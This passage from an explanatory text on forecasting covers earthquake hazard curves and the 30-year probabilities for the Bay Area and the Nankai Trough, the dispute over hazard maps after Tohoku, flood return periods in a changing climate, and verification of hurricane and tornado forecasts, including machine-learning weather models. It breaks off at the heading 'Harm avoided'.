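Seismologists first list the known faults that could shake the site, along with zones of scattered earthquakes not tied to a known fault. They then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. They use the Gutenberg-Richter law for small and moderate earthquakes, and rely on how fast the fault is moving and the traces old earthquakes left in the soil for the largest ones.

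Next they estimate the shaking that each earthquake would cause at the site. A ground-motion model, which researchers fit to thousands of recordings, gives the typical shaking for an earthquake of a given size at a given distance, and how widely recordings scatter around it. The scatter is large, and two places equally far from the same earthquake can shake very differently, depending on the direction of the rupture and the rock the waves pass through.

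Suppose a town lies 20 kilometres from both a fault that has a magnitude 7 earthquake about every 200 years and a zone that has a magnitude 6 about every 50 years. The typical shaking in the town is 0.2 g from the larger earthquake and 0.1 g from the smaller one, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose about two-thirds of recordings fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical value, which is a realistic spread. Each time it happened, the larger earthquake would then have a 50% chance of causing shaking above 0.2 g, and the smaller one about a 12% chance.

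The last step is addition. The magnitude 7 earthquake has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year and exceeds 0.2 g in half of cases, so it contributes 0.25% a year. The magnitude 6 has a 2% chance and exceeds 0.2 g in 12% of cases, which also comes to about 0.25%. The town can therefore expect shaking above 0.2 g at a rate of 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. The same sum for other strengths gives a hazard curve:

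| Shaking stronger than | From the magnitude 7 | From the magnitude 6 | Total per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 0.44% | 1.00% | 1.44% | 70 years |
| 0.2 g | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.50% | 200 years |
| 0.3 g | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 520 years |
| 0.4 g | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1,200 years |

Engineers choose a return period and use the curve to find the corresponding shaking, which for 475 years is 0.29 g in this town. To make a map, a computer repeats the calculation for thousands of points, with hundreds of sources and every magnitude. The scatter in shaking strongly affects the results. If each earthquake always produced exactly its typical shaking, the chance of 0.3 g in the table would be zero.

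Experts often disagree about the inputs, so they run the calculation for many combinations of plausible values and weight the results by how credible they find each one. An error in one earthquake's rate can have a modest effect on the result. If the magnitude 7 earthquake came every 400 years instead of every 200, the 475-year shaking would fall only from 0.29 g to 0.25 g. Leaving an earthquake off the list is a worse problem, because no later step can put it back.

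### What "10% in 50 years" means

Many building codes use the level of shaking that a site has a 10% chance of exceeding at least once in 50 years. If such shaking arrives at random, at a constant average rate of once every T years, the chance of none in t years is exp(−t/T). The chance of at least one is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

For a return period of T = 475 years, the probability of exceedance in t = 50 years is 1 − exp(−50/475), or about 10%. Some maps instead use 2% in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years.

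In any stretch of 475 years, shaking with a 475-year return period has a 63% chance of occurring at least once, a 37% chance of not occurring, and a 26% chance of occurring two or more times, so it does not come regularly every 475 years. Under a constant rate, a town that has just had this shaking still has a 10% chance of having it again in the next 50 years. Shaking can also exceed the mapped value. In the example, a school built for 0.29 g has a 4% chance of experiencing more than 0.4 g within 50 years.

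### Chances that grow with time

The constant-rate formula treats a fault that slipped last year the same as one that last slipped two centuries ago. Stick-slip motion suggests that the second fault is closer to failure, and time-dependent models try to account for this by basing the probability on the time since the last large earthquake. In the widely used Brownian passage time (BPT) model, stress on the fault rises at a steady average rate with random fluctuations, and the fault slips when the stress reaches a limit. The model's only parameters are the average interval between earthquakes and a measure of how much the intervals vary.

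If a fault has an earthquake every 100 years on average, a constant-rate model gives a 26% chance of one in the next 30 years, no matter how long ago the last one was. If the intervals typically vary by about 25 years, the Brownian passage time (BPT) model gives a chance of less than one in a million just after an earthquake and 61% after 80 years without another. If they vary by about 50 years, the chance after 80 years is 44%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how regular the fault is, which seismologists usually have to judge from a handful of earthquakes.

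In a time-dependent model, the estimated chance of an earthquake keeps rising until one happens. Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, recalculates its figures every January. In 2026 it raised the 30-year chance of a magnitude 7.8 to 8.5 earthquake off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, from around 80% to around 90%, according to Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026). In a constant-rate model, each quiet year is instead slight evidence that the rate is lower than people thought. A long quiet period can therefore mean that an earthquake is near or that the model is wrong. At Parkfield the model was wrong, and the expected earthquake came nearly twelve years after the deadline.

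### The San Francisco Bay Area

In September 2026 the USGS estimated a 74.1% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years, up from its earlier estimate of 72% for 2014 to 2043 (*Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, 2016). The agency did the new calculation at the San Francisco Chronicle's request, according to Quarnstrom's *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (2026).

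The figure rose because time had passed without a major earthquake, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The chance for the San Andreas Fault rose most, from 21.9% to 25.5%. The Hayward-Rodgers Creek system, which runs under the crowded eastern side of the bay, had the highest chance, at 34.3%.

Changes in method have moved the Bay Area estimate more than the passage of time has. A working group put it at 62% in 2002, and the USGS's *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* gave 63%. In 2014, a new model, better fault maps and data from recent earthquakes raised it nine percentage points to 72%. The next twelve years, which were quiet, added about two points. KQED reported that the new model also raised the 30-year chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake somewhere in California from 4.7% to 7%. The model allowed a rupture to jump from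 one fault to another, which puts more of the slip into fewer, larger earthquakes.

If the rate were constant, a 74.1% chance over 30 years would mean 0.045 earthquakes a year (−ln(1 − 0.741)/30). The chance would be about 4.4% in any one year and about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,160, in any one week. The old figure of 72% is equivalent to 4.2% a year, so the increase that made the news raised the yearly chance by about a quarter of a percentage point.

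The same rate means one such earthquake every 22 years on average. The last was the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989, nearly 37 years before the new estimate. At a constant rate, about one gap in five would be at least that long, so the current one is not very surprising.

The Bay Area figure is also much higher than the chance for any one fault. If the faults slipped independently, the San Andreas and Hayward-Rodgers Creek faults together would give a 51% chance, and all the lesser faults would account for the rest of the figure. Similarly, a Japanese estimate for the Kinki region, around Osaka and Kyoto, puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or larger within 30 years at 50% to 60%, although the likeliest single fault zone has only a 14% chance, according to SETN's *不只南海海槽！日本近畿7活斷層升「S級」 30年強震機率破六成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

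Unlike these numbers, the hazard map shows the chance that a particular house will shake hard, and it also counts smaller earthquakes close by. The 2024 national map gives the Bay Area at least a 95% chance of damaging shaking within 100 years (Fonstein, 2024).

### Two answers for the Nankai Trough

Off south-western Japan, one plate slides beneath another along the Nankai Trough, a valley in the sea floor about 700 kilometres long. In January 2025 the Earthquake Research Committee raised the 30-year chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there from 70–80% to about 80% (Jiji Press, *Japan Raises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability to Some 80 Pct*). An official said the chance was rising by about one percent a year (Inquirer, *Japan panel says 'megaquake' probability up to 82%*). In September 2025 the committee replaced the single figure with two ranges, "60% to 90% or higher" and "20% to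 50%". The panel said the revision did not mean the risk had grown (The Star, *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough*).

The 80% estimate was based on changes in land height at the port of Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku. Each great earthquake on the trough lifts the port, and the land then slowly sinks until the next one. The 1707 earthquake raised the port by about 1.8 metres, and the next came 147 years later. The 1854 earthquake raised it by about 1.2 metres, and the next came after about 90 years. This suggested that a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the wait for the next one is longer. Seismologists call this the time-predictable model. The 1946 earthquake raised the port by 1.15 metres, which implied a wait of 88 years, until about 2035.

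The committee used this rule only for the Nankai Trough. It had no harbour records for other offshore earthquakes, so for those it used the BPT model with only the dates of past earthquakes. In 2013 that method gave a probability of 10% to 30% for Nankai, compared with 60% to 70% from the harbour records. The committee put the lower figure in its explanatory notes but not in the main text, and updated only the higher one each year, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official summary of the revision.

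The harbour measurements are less certain than the 80% implied. The committee re-examined the old documents in the full evaluation, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025). One family's papers record the depth of the harbour about 50 years after the 1707 earthquake, so the figure may include later ground movement or building work. Nobody is sure which of two kinds of measuring rod the surveyors used. The committee now puts the rise at 1.83 metres in 1707 and 1.13 metres in 1854, each with a standard deviation of about half a metre. Only the 1946 figure, 1.02 metres, is precise, to within about 6 centimetres. These estimates leave roughly a one in six chance that the 1854 rise was at least as large as the 1707 rise, in which case the pattern behind the rule would not hold.

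Another objection is that one harbour has to represent the whole trough. If the rule holds, the port should sink by about 11 millimetres a year between earthquakes, but recent surveys found 5 to 7. Studies of small earthquakes that repeat on the same patch of fault found that the rule does not work for them, and it also failed at Parkfield. However, one study found that the rule fits the Nankai record back to 684 if the unusual 1605 earthquake, which caused a large tsunami but little shaking, is left out.

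The committee kept using the harbour data but allowed for errors in it. Its new model lets stress build up unevenly, makes the expected wait for the next earthquake proportional to the harbour's last rise, and treats each rise as a range of possible values. According to the STAR-E Project's *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025), the model builds on 2002 work by Ogata, who also introduced ETAS. The new model's average wait is 96 years, and by January 2025 about 79 years had passed since the last earthquake. The plain BPT model, fitted to the six great earthquakes since 1361, gives an average of 117 years. A constant rate would give about a 20% chance of a great earthquake within 30 years.

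| Period from January 2025 | Harbour and dates | Dates only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | almost 0 to 40% | 0.07 to 9% |
| 20 years | 20 to 80% | 6 to 30% |
| 30 years | 60 to 90% or higher | 20 to 50% |
| 40 years | 80 to 90% or higher | 40 to 70% |
| 50 years | about 90% or higher | 60 to 90% |

Each range covers the middle 70% of the model's results, so even if the model is right there is a 30% chance that the true figure lies outside. "Or higher" comes from a rounding rule under which the committee writes anything of 94.5% or more as "90% or higher", which is why Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gave the range as 60% to 94.5% or higher. The two models' results differ most at 30 and 40 years, where their ranges do not overlap, and 30 years is the period that the government publicises.

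JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, says it is incorrect to join the ranges into "20% to 90%", as many readers naturally would. Each range depends on its own assumption about how the trough works, and a figure of 55% lies outside both. Makers of hazard maps routinely weight models and average them, but the committee did not, because it held that the evidence could not show which of the two models was better. Equal weights would also have been a judgement. They would have given a little over 50%, based on the harbour model's average of about 70% and the middle of the other range.

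The committee did advise officials to tell residents mainly that the trough is in the top of three ranks. For offshore earthquakes, that rank starts at 26%, the chance over 30 years of an event that happens once a century on average. For faults on land, it starts at only 3%, according to News On Japan's *Eight Kinki Fault Zones Ranked at Highest Alert Level for Major Earthquakes*, and the fault behind the July 2026 Kumamoto earthquake was in that rank. The committee advised officials who need a number to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt.

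This is reasonable advice for a household, which should fix its bookcases to the wall whether the probability is 20% or 90%. It is less good for an insurer or a city treasurer, who might well decide differently at 20% than at 90%. It also meant that news reports soon left out the lower range. A Kyodo story in the South China Morning Post, *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (July 2026), and News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* in November both gave only the higher range as the government's estimate.

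Local officials disliked having two figures. The mayor of Shizuoka, Takashi Namba, called the gap "extremely confusing" for citizens and asked the government for a clearer explanation, Tokyo Weekender reported. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared the wider range would make people take disaster prevention less seriously. Wakayama prefecture said it could not tell how residents would react, and Kochi prefecture, where the harbour is, expected to focus on the higher figure. The committee conceded that two probabilities might be harder to understand, according to Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*, but said they were the best science available.

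Publishing two probabilities is awkward, but the single 80% was misleading because it hid a disagreement the committee had known about since at least 2013. More data may not settle that disagreement soon. *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) described a seabed study that found the locked part of the trough is much less fixed than scientists had believed. If so, both models may be too simple.

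### Tohoku and the dispute over maps

The committee had already left a possible earthquake out of an earlier hazard assessment. Before 2011, it divided the plate boundary off north-eastern Japan into segments and expected them to break more or less separately. It gave the segment off Miyagi a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together over a length of about 500 kilometres, causing a magnitude 9.0 earthquake that released about 180 times the energy of a magnitude 7.5. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami.

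The forecast for Miyagi was right about the place and period, but the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion acknowledges that it had not been able to include an earthquake as large as the one that occurred. The national hazard map had also shown a fairly low chance of strong shaking in Fukushima and northern Ibaraki, where the shaking was severe.

Geller, who had argued in the 1990s that earthquakes cannot be predicted, discussed the case a month later in *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011). He pointed out that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck an area the map rated as relatively safe. The areas the map emphasised most, the Nankai Trough and its neighbours, had stayed quiet. He concluded that seismologists could not reliably tell the more dangerous parts of Japan from the less dangerous, and that the government should tell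 people the whole country was at risk.

In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) extended the criticism to the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, both of which struck areas that maps had marked as low hazard. They attributed the failures to bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck. They recommended stating the uncertainties openly and testing each map against simple alternatives, such as one that gives the same hazard everywhere.

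Wyss, Geller's opponent in 1997, also criticized the maps. In *Errors in expected human losses due to incorrect seismic hazard estimates* (2012), he and two colleagues estimated how many deaths a worldwide hazard map would have implied for the deadliest recent earthquakes. Their estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Defenders of the method replied that critics had misunderstood the maps. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) made this case in *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in or Misunderstandings of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?* If a 475-year map is accurate, shaking should exceed the mapped value at about a tenth of sites every 50 years. Among 1,000 sites far enough apart to shake independently, that means about two sites in an average year. A few such cases therefore cannot refute the map, just as rain does not refute a forecast with a 10% chance of rain.

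The defenders are right that a list of disasters is not a fair test of a hazard map. Geller and Wyss took their examples from places that an earthquake had just devastated, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. A fair test would check whether earthquakes in low-hazard places happen more often than the map predicts, which requires also counting the places that stayed quiet.

But their reply works less well for Tohoku. An assessment that leaves out magnitude 9 earthquakes in effect gives them a probability of zero, and a single one is enough to refute that forecast. The error was in the list of sources, not in the calculation that followed, so it does not discredit the method itself. That distinction does not help users, who get only the finished map. The committee now includes an earthquake of about magnitude 9 in its assessment of the Nankai Trough, although it has found no trace of one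 there in the historical or geological record. It estimates that such an earthquake is at least ten times rarer than the usual great earthquakes there.

### Maps against recorded shaking

A hazard map can be tested by comparing it with the shaking that many sites experienced over a long time. Japan has unusually good records for this because officials, monks and diarists described earthquake damage for centuries. In *Comparing the performance of Japan's earthquake hazard maps to uniform and randomized maps*, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) checked the national maps against 510 years of shaking. For comparison, they also tested a map that gave every site the same hazard and maps that randomly shuffled the official values among the sites.

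The maps were scored in two ways. The first score compares the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value with the share expected. For a 475-year map and a 510-year record, the expected share is 1 − exp(−510/475), or 66%. The actual share was smaller, and both the uniform and the shuffled maps did better than the official ones on this score. The second score uses the squared difference between the strongest shaking at each site and the mapped value, and on this score the official maps did better than the other two kinds.

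The two results are compatible. A map could pass the first test by predicting impossibly strong shaking at 34% of sites and none at the other 66%, so the first score doesn't measure whether the map puts the danger in the right places. The second score does, and it suggests that Geller went too far when he said that seismologists could not tell one part of Japan from another. The official maps seem to rank places usefully but set the overall level too high. For engineers, overestimating the shaking is a more tolerable error than underestimating it, though it makes buildings more expensive.

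Salditch and colleagues (2020), in *The California Historical Intensity Mapping Project*, reinterpreted reports of shaking from 162 years of Californian earthquakes. They too found that the hazard maps predicted stronger shaking than people had described. The maps may overestimate the hazard, or those 162 years may have had less shaking than usual. The comparison may also be inaccurate, because researchers have to estimate ground acceleration from descriptions of damage such as cracked chimneys and fallen plaster.

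The mapmakers knew about the past earthquakes and used many of them as inputs, so these studies are not prospective tests and are biased towards the maps. Good agreement would therefore be partly automatic, which makes the poor result on the first score stronger evidence against the maps. Neighbouring sites are also not independent of one another. A prospective test of 475-year shaking would need many countries and several decades to give a clear answer.

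### "Hundred-year" floods in a changing climate

Flood maps use the same arithmetic. A house at the edge of the zone with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, and "hundred-year flood" can be misread in the same ways as "475-year shaking". Hydrologists have one advantage over seismologists because a river gauge records a peak flow every year.

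*Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argues that water planners can no longer assume a constant rate of floods. Tectonic plates will move at almost the same speed in 2060 as today, but the weather will change. Air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the heaviest downpours become heavier, and higher seas raise the level from which every coastal storm surge starts. If the yearly chance of a flood rises steadily from 1% to 2% over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 36%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance stays at 1%.

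Maps go out of date even without such a trend. In 2018 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration raised its estimate of Houston's hundred-year rainfall over 24 hours from about 13 inches to 18. The old hundred-year rainfall became roughly a 25-year one. At least part of the increase comes from using a longer record, which included Hurricane Harvey in 2017, so warming alone does not explain it. A longer record nearly always improves an earthquake estimate, but the older half of a flood record describes a climate that no longer exists. The mapmaker therefore has to choose between a short record, which is more affected by chance, and a long one that is partly out of date.

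## The record of storm forecasts and warnings

Storm forecasters can check their work much sooner than the makers of earthquake hazard maps. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm and hurricane in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest sustained winds at fixed times up to five days ahead. After the season, the agency compares each forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. One storm can supply dozens of prospective tests, but they are not independent, because a forecaster who misjudges a storm in the morning will probably still misjudge it that night.

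### Errors in track and strength

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season, when the agency issued 240 forecasts. The table compares these errors with those of two formulas that use only the storm's current behaviour and the history of past storms, not the state of the atmosphere that day.

| Average error, Atlantic | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
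|---|---|---|---|
| Position, 2025 | 60 km | 158 km | 300 km |
| Position, 2020–2024 | 64 km | 166 km | 343 km |
| Position, reference, 2025 | 165 km | 544 km | 812 km |
| Wind speed, 2025 | 11 mph | 18 mph | 23 mph |
| Wind speed, 2020–2024 | 8 mph | 13 mph | 16 mph |
| Wind speed, reference, 2025 | 15 mph | 36 mph | 43 mph |

Position errors in forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, so a three-day error that now averages 158 kilometres would once have been about 630. Errors at four and five days have fallen by 60% to 70%. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, reported record accuracy at every lead time in 2024, a year before the agency began using machine-learning models in its daily work. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from physics-based models, better observations and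 combining several models. Forecasts for the eastern Pacific in 2025 were among the most accurate ever, but the longer trend there has flattened in recent years.

Wind speed forecasts have improved more slowly. In 2025, the average error three days ahead was 45% higher than in the previous five years. The reference formula's error was 65% higher, which means the storms were unusually hard to forecast, so the agency's skill rose from 43% to 50%. The agency still missed both of its federal targets for forecasts two days ahead, which are fixed and do not adjust for the difficulty of the season. The position error was 99 kilometres against a target of 96, and the wind error was 16 mph against about 12.

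A few very bad forecasts pull the mean error above the median at every lead time. Errors are smaller for strong hurricanes than for weak storms. They are also smaller when a storm threatens the US coast, probably because aircraft then fly into it and collect more data.

### Otis and Melissa

Many of the worst surprises come from rapid intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, which made up about 10% of all forecasts. The agency scores these forecasts by dividing the number of times rapid intensification was correctly forecast by the number of times it was forecast, occurred, or both. Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts would score 28 out of 123, or 0.23. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher on this measure than any of the models the forecasters used.

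Hurricanes Otis and Melissa show how widely forecast results vary. Otis struck Acapulco, Mexico, on 25 October 2023, and Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Both were Category 5 hurricanes, the highest class, which has sustained winds of at least 157 mph.

| Storm | Hours before landfall | Winds at the time | Strongest winds forecast | Winds at landfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otis | 22 | 65 mph | 85 mph | 160 mph |
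| Otis | 16 | 70 mph | 90 mph | 160 mph |
| Otis | 10 | 125 mph | 140 mph | 160 mph |
| Melissa | 116 | 45 mph | 145 mph | 185 mph |
| Melissa | 92 | 65 mph | 155 mph | 185 mph |
| Melissa | 68 | 90 mph | 160 mph | 185 mph |

The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023), issued 22 hours before landfall, gave about a 1 in 4 chance of rapid strengthening. Six hours later, *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023) forecast a stronger storm than most of the models did. An Air Force aircraft then flew through the eye and measured winds near 125 mph. Only then, ten hours before landfall, did *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) tell people to expect an extremely dangerous hurricane. Otis's winds had increased by more than 100 mph in 21 hours.

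No model correctly forecast the strength of Hurricane Otis. Reinhart and Reinhart (2024), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Otis*, found that some early model runs showed the storm falling apart because they predicted dry air and strong wind shear (a change of wind with height, which tilts a storm and weakens it). The shear was weaker than forecast. Otis was also small and far from instruments, and satellite estimates put its winds at 70 to 105 mph when they had probably reached 115. The US global model got the storm's path badly wrong, keeping Otis offshore, while the European model forecast the path best. Two days ahead, the official wind forecasts missed by an average of 59 mph, four times the usual error and worse than the formula used for comparison.

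The 1 in 4 estimate may have been correct. If rapid intensification occurs in roughly one forecast in ten, it was a probability gain of about 2.5. But the main forecast gave only one wind speed for each 12-hour step, and a figure of 85 mph does not show a 1 in 4 chance of a much stronger storm. The hurricane warning went out 21 hours before tropical-storm winds reached Acapulco, compared with the usual 36.

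The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa were much better. Nearly five days before landfall, Melissa was a disorganised tropical storm, but the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) forecast a Category 4 hurricane. All 50 runs of an ensemble from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, showed winds of at least 111 mph. The next day, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) called Category 5 a distinct possibility, and on 25 October *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) forecast it. About four-fifths of the DeepMind runs peaked at that strength, as did one US regional hurricane model.

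Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, credit the agency with almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. This is slightly generous, because the forecast of 25 October had Melissa reaching Category 5 a day before landfall and weakening to Category 4 by the time it came ashore. The forecast peak wind speed was also 30 mph too low. These errors mattered little to people in Jamaica, since forecasters said in the same discussion that the two categories would do about the same damage.

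*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* (Reinhart) shows that, over Hurricane Melissa's whole life, the official forecasts had smaller wind errors than every model up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. On 22 October the official forecast predicted a stronger storm than most models did, including DeepMind's, according to Lowry's *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*. On 23 October the average track of the DeepMind runs jumped from one side of the range of models to the other. The runs within each of the two ensembles from ECMWF, the European weather centre, differed widely from one another. News coverage gave most of the credit to the DeepMind model. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the models had disagreed a week before landfall and that DeepMind's got the path and strength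 right.

The contrast between Otis and Melissa reflects real progress, but Melissa was also an easier case. It moved slowly over very warm water for days, aircraft visited it repeatedly, and its eye was visible on Jamaica's radar. A better comparison for Otis is Hurricane Erick, which strengthened rapidly before striking southern Mexico in June 2025. The agency again forecast too little strengthening. The DeepMind model was not yet available, so it is not known whether it would have done better. Forecasters can also predict too much strengthening, as they did for Tropical Storm Jerry in October 2025.

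### How machine-learning models learn from past weather

A physics-based model calculates the next state of the air from equations, while a machine-learning model is fitted to examples. The examples usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the weather every few hours over several decades, which a physics-based model produces from old observations. The trainers give the network the weather at noon on a day in 1994, for example, and it outputs an estimate for 6 p.m. A program measures how far the estimate is from the reconstruction and slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Forty-five years contain about 66,000 of these six-hour steps, and the training goes through them many times. To forecast five days ahead, the trained network starts from today's weather and predicts six hours at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next,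 for 20 steps.

Training a model to minimise squared error can make its storms too weak. If the starting weather makes a storm equally likely to reach 80 or 160 mph, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 120 mph. Newer models avoid this by adding randomness and producing many separate forecasts, and their trainers judge the whole set with a proper scoring rule. Reanalyses also blur hurricanes, because their grid boxes are typically about 30 kilometres wide. DeepMind therefore trained its hurricane model on records of tropical cyclones from the past 45 years as well as on global weather data, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

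Cangialosi and colleagues compared models on the same set of 2025 Atlantic forecasts. The set leaves out the season's first two storms, so the official figures differ a little from those above.

| Average error | Position, 1 day | Position, 3 days | Position, 5 days | Wind, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 17 mph |
| DeepMind ensemble average | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 17 mph |
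| European physics-based model | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 34 mph |
| US global physics-based model | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 30 mph |
| US regional hurricane model | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 19 mph |

In the eastern Pacific, the three-day position error was 84 kilometres for DeepMind's model and 97 for the official forecast, but the model's wind errors were larger at every lead time. Forecasters could see the model's output and often blended it into their own track, so the official forecasts are not independent of it. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts of a few storms. The agency published its last two annual reports in March and April, so the 2026 scores should appear in spring 2027.

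### Storms and temperatures beyond the training data

A network fitted to past weather might fail on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training several versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. Averaging cannot explain the difference, since both versions were trained with the same method.

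Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. This may be why DeepMind's model could forecast Melissa. According to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, Melissa's peak winds of 190 mph only tied the Atlantic record, set by Hurricane Allen in 1980, and Hurricane Patricia had reached 215 mph in the eastern Pacific in 2015. Melissa was very rare, but its forecasts did not show whether the model can predict a storm stronger than any on record.

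In 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind from a single run of the European physics-based model with those from machine-learning models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The machine-learning models had larger errors at nearly all lead times. They forecast temperatures too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken.

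Wessel and colleagues replied that a fair test must compare probability forecasts, and in their comparison two machine-learning ensembles beat the European one for heat. That answers much of the criticism for heat, but they did not examine cold or wind. Their result is consistent with Sun and colleagues', because a temperature slightly above the local record has usually occurred somewhere else in the training data, whereas removing every strong hurricane leaves a model nothing similar to learn from. The weakness is likely to matter most for events without precedent anywhere, which will become more common as the climate warms.

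### Calibration of storm probabilities

The best-documented storm probabilities are the Hurricane Center's estimates of the chance that a disturbance will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, given in steps of 10%. The center made 664 of these forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were close to the observed rates, although disturbances given a 70% to 90% chance became cyclones somewhat more often than forecast. The seven-day forecasts were too low at 10% to 30%. Over 2023 to 2025, the seven-day forecasts were too low at most levels, and in the eastern Pacific in 2025 they were too low from 10% to 80%.

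Forecasters could correct such a consistent error by raising their seven-day probabilities. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because a disturbance that takes a week to develop appears in up to 28 successive outlooks, and only 13 named storms formed in the Atlantic that year. The pooled three-year figures are therefore the better guide.

Calibration is much harder to check for the probabilities that matter most. Early on 25 October 2025, 41 of the 50 DeepMind runs had Melissa reaching Category 4 or 5 within 60 hours, according to the National Hurricane Center, a raw probability of 82%. Melissa did reach that strength, but testing whether 82% was the right probability would take dozens of storms with similar forecasts, and the Atlantic has only a few storms that strong in a typical year.

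### Tornado warnings

The National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. In recent years, forecasters have warned of roughly 60% of tornadoes beforehand, about 70% of warnings have been false alarms, and the average lead time has been eight to ten minutes. That average includes tornadoes without a warning as zero, so the average for those with one is nearer 14 minutes.

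Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts had a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm ratio of 72%, almost the same as today's warnings. But each of his forecasts covered a district about the size of a state for hours at a time, while a modern warning usually covers a few towns for 30 to 45 minutes. Neither score reflects how much more precise modern warnings are.

The hit rate and the false alarm ratio pull against each other because forecasters have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose radar shows rotation in 1,400 storms in a season:

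| Rotation on radar | Storms | Chance of a tornado | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Moderate | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

If forecasters warn only for strong rotation, they catch 50 of the 100 tornadoes, and half their warnings are false. If they add the moderate cases, the hit rate and the false alarm ratio both rise to 80%. If they warn for every case, they catch all the tornadoes, but 93% of their warnings are false. Forecasters also trade lead time against false alarms. A forecaster who waits five more minutes to see whether the rotation tightens will issue fewer false alarms, but people will have five minutes less to reach shelter.

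*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* tracks warning scores from 1986 to 2016. From about 2012, forecasters required more evidence before issuing a warning. The false alarm ratio and the hit rate both fell, and overall skill hardly changed. A 2025 report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the service had met its false alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its targets for hit rate and lead time.

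Only better information can improve all three scores together, because it helps forecasters tell which storms will produce tornadoes. One attempt to provide it is the Warn-on-Forecast System, an ensemble of fine-scale storm forecasts that restarts frequently from new radar data. *2025 in a Flash* (2026), from the US government's National Severe Storms Laboratory, reports that the system has given lead times of up to two hours. That is a best case, and the weather service was still using the system on a trial basis in 2025. A two-hour average is unlikely because individual thunderstorms are predictable only for an hour or so.

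### Harm avoided

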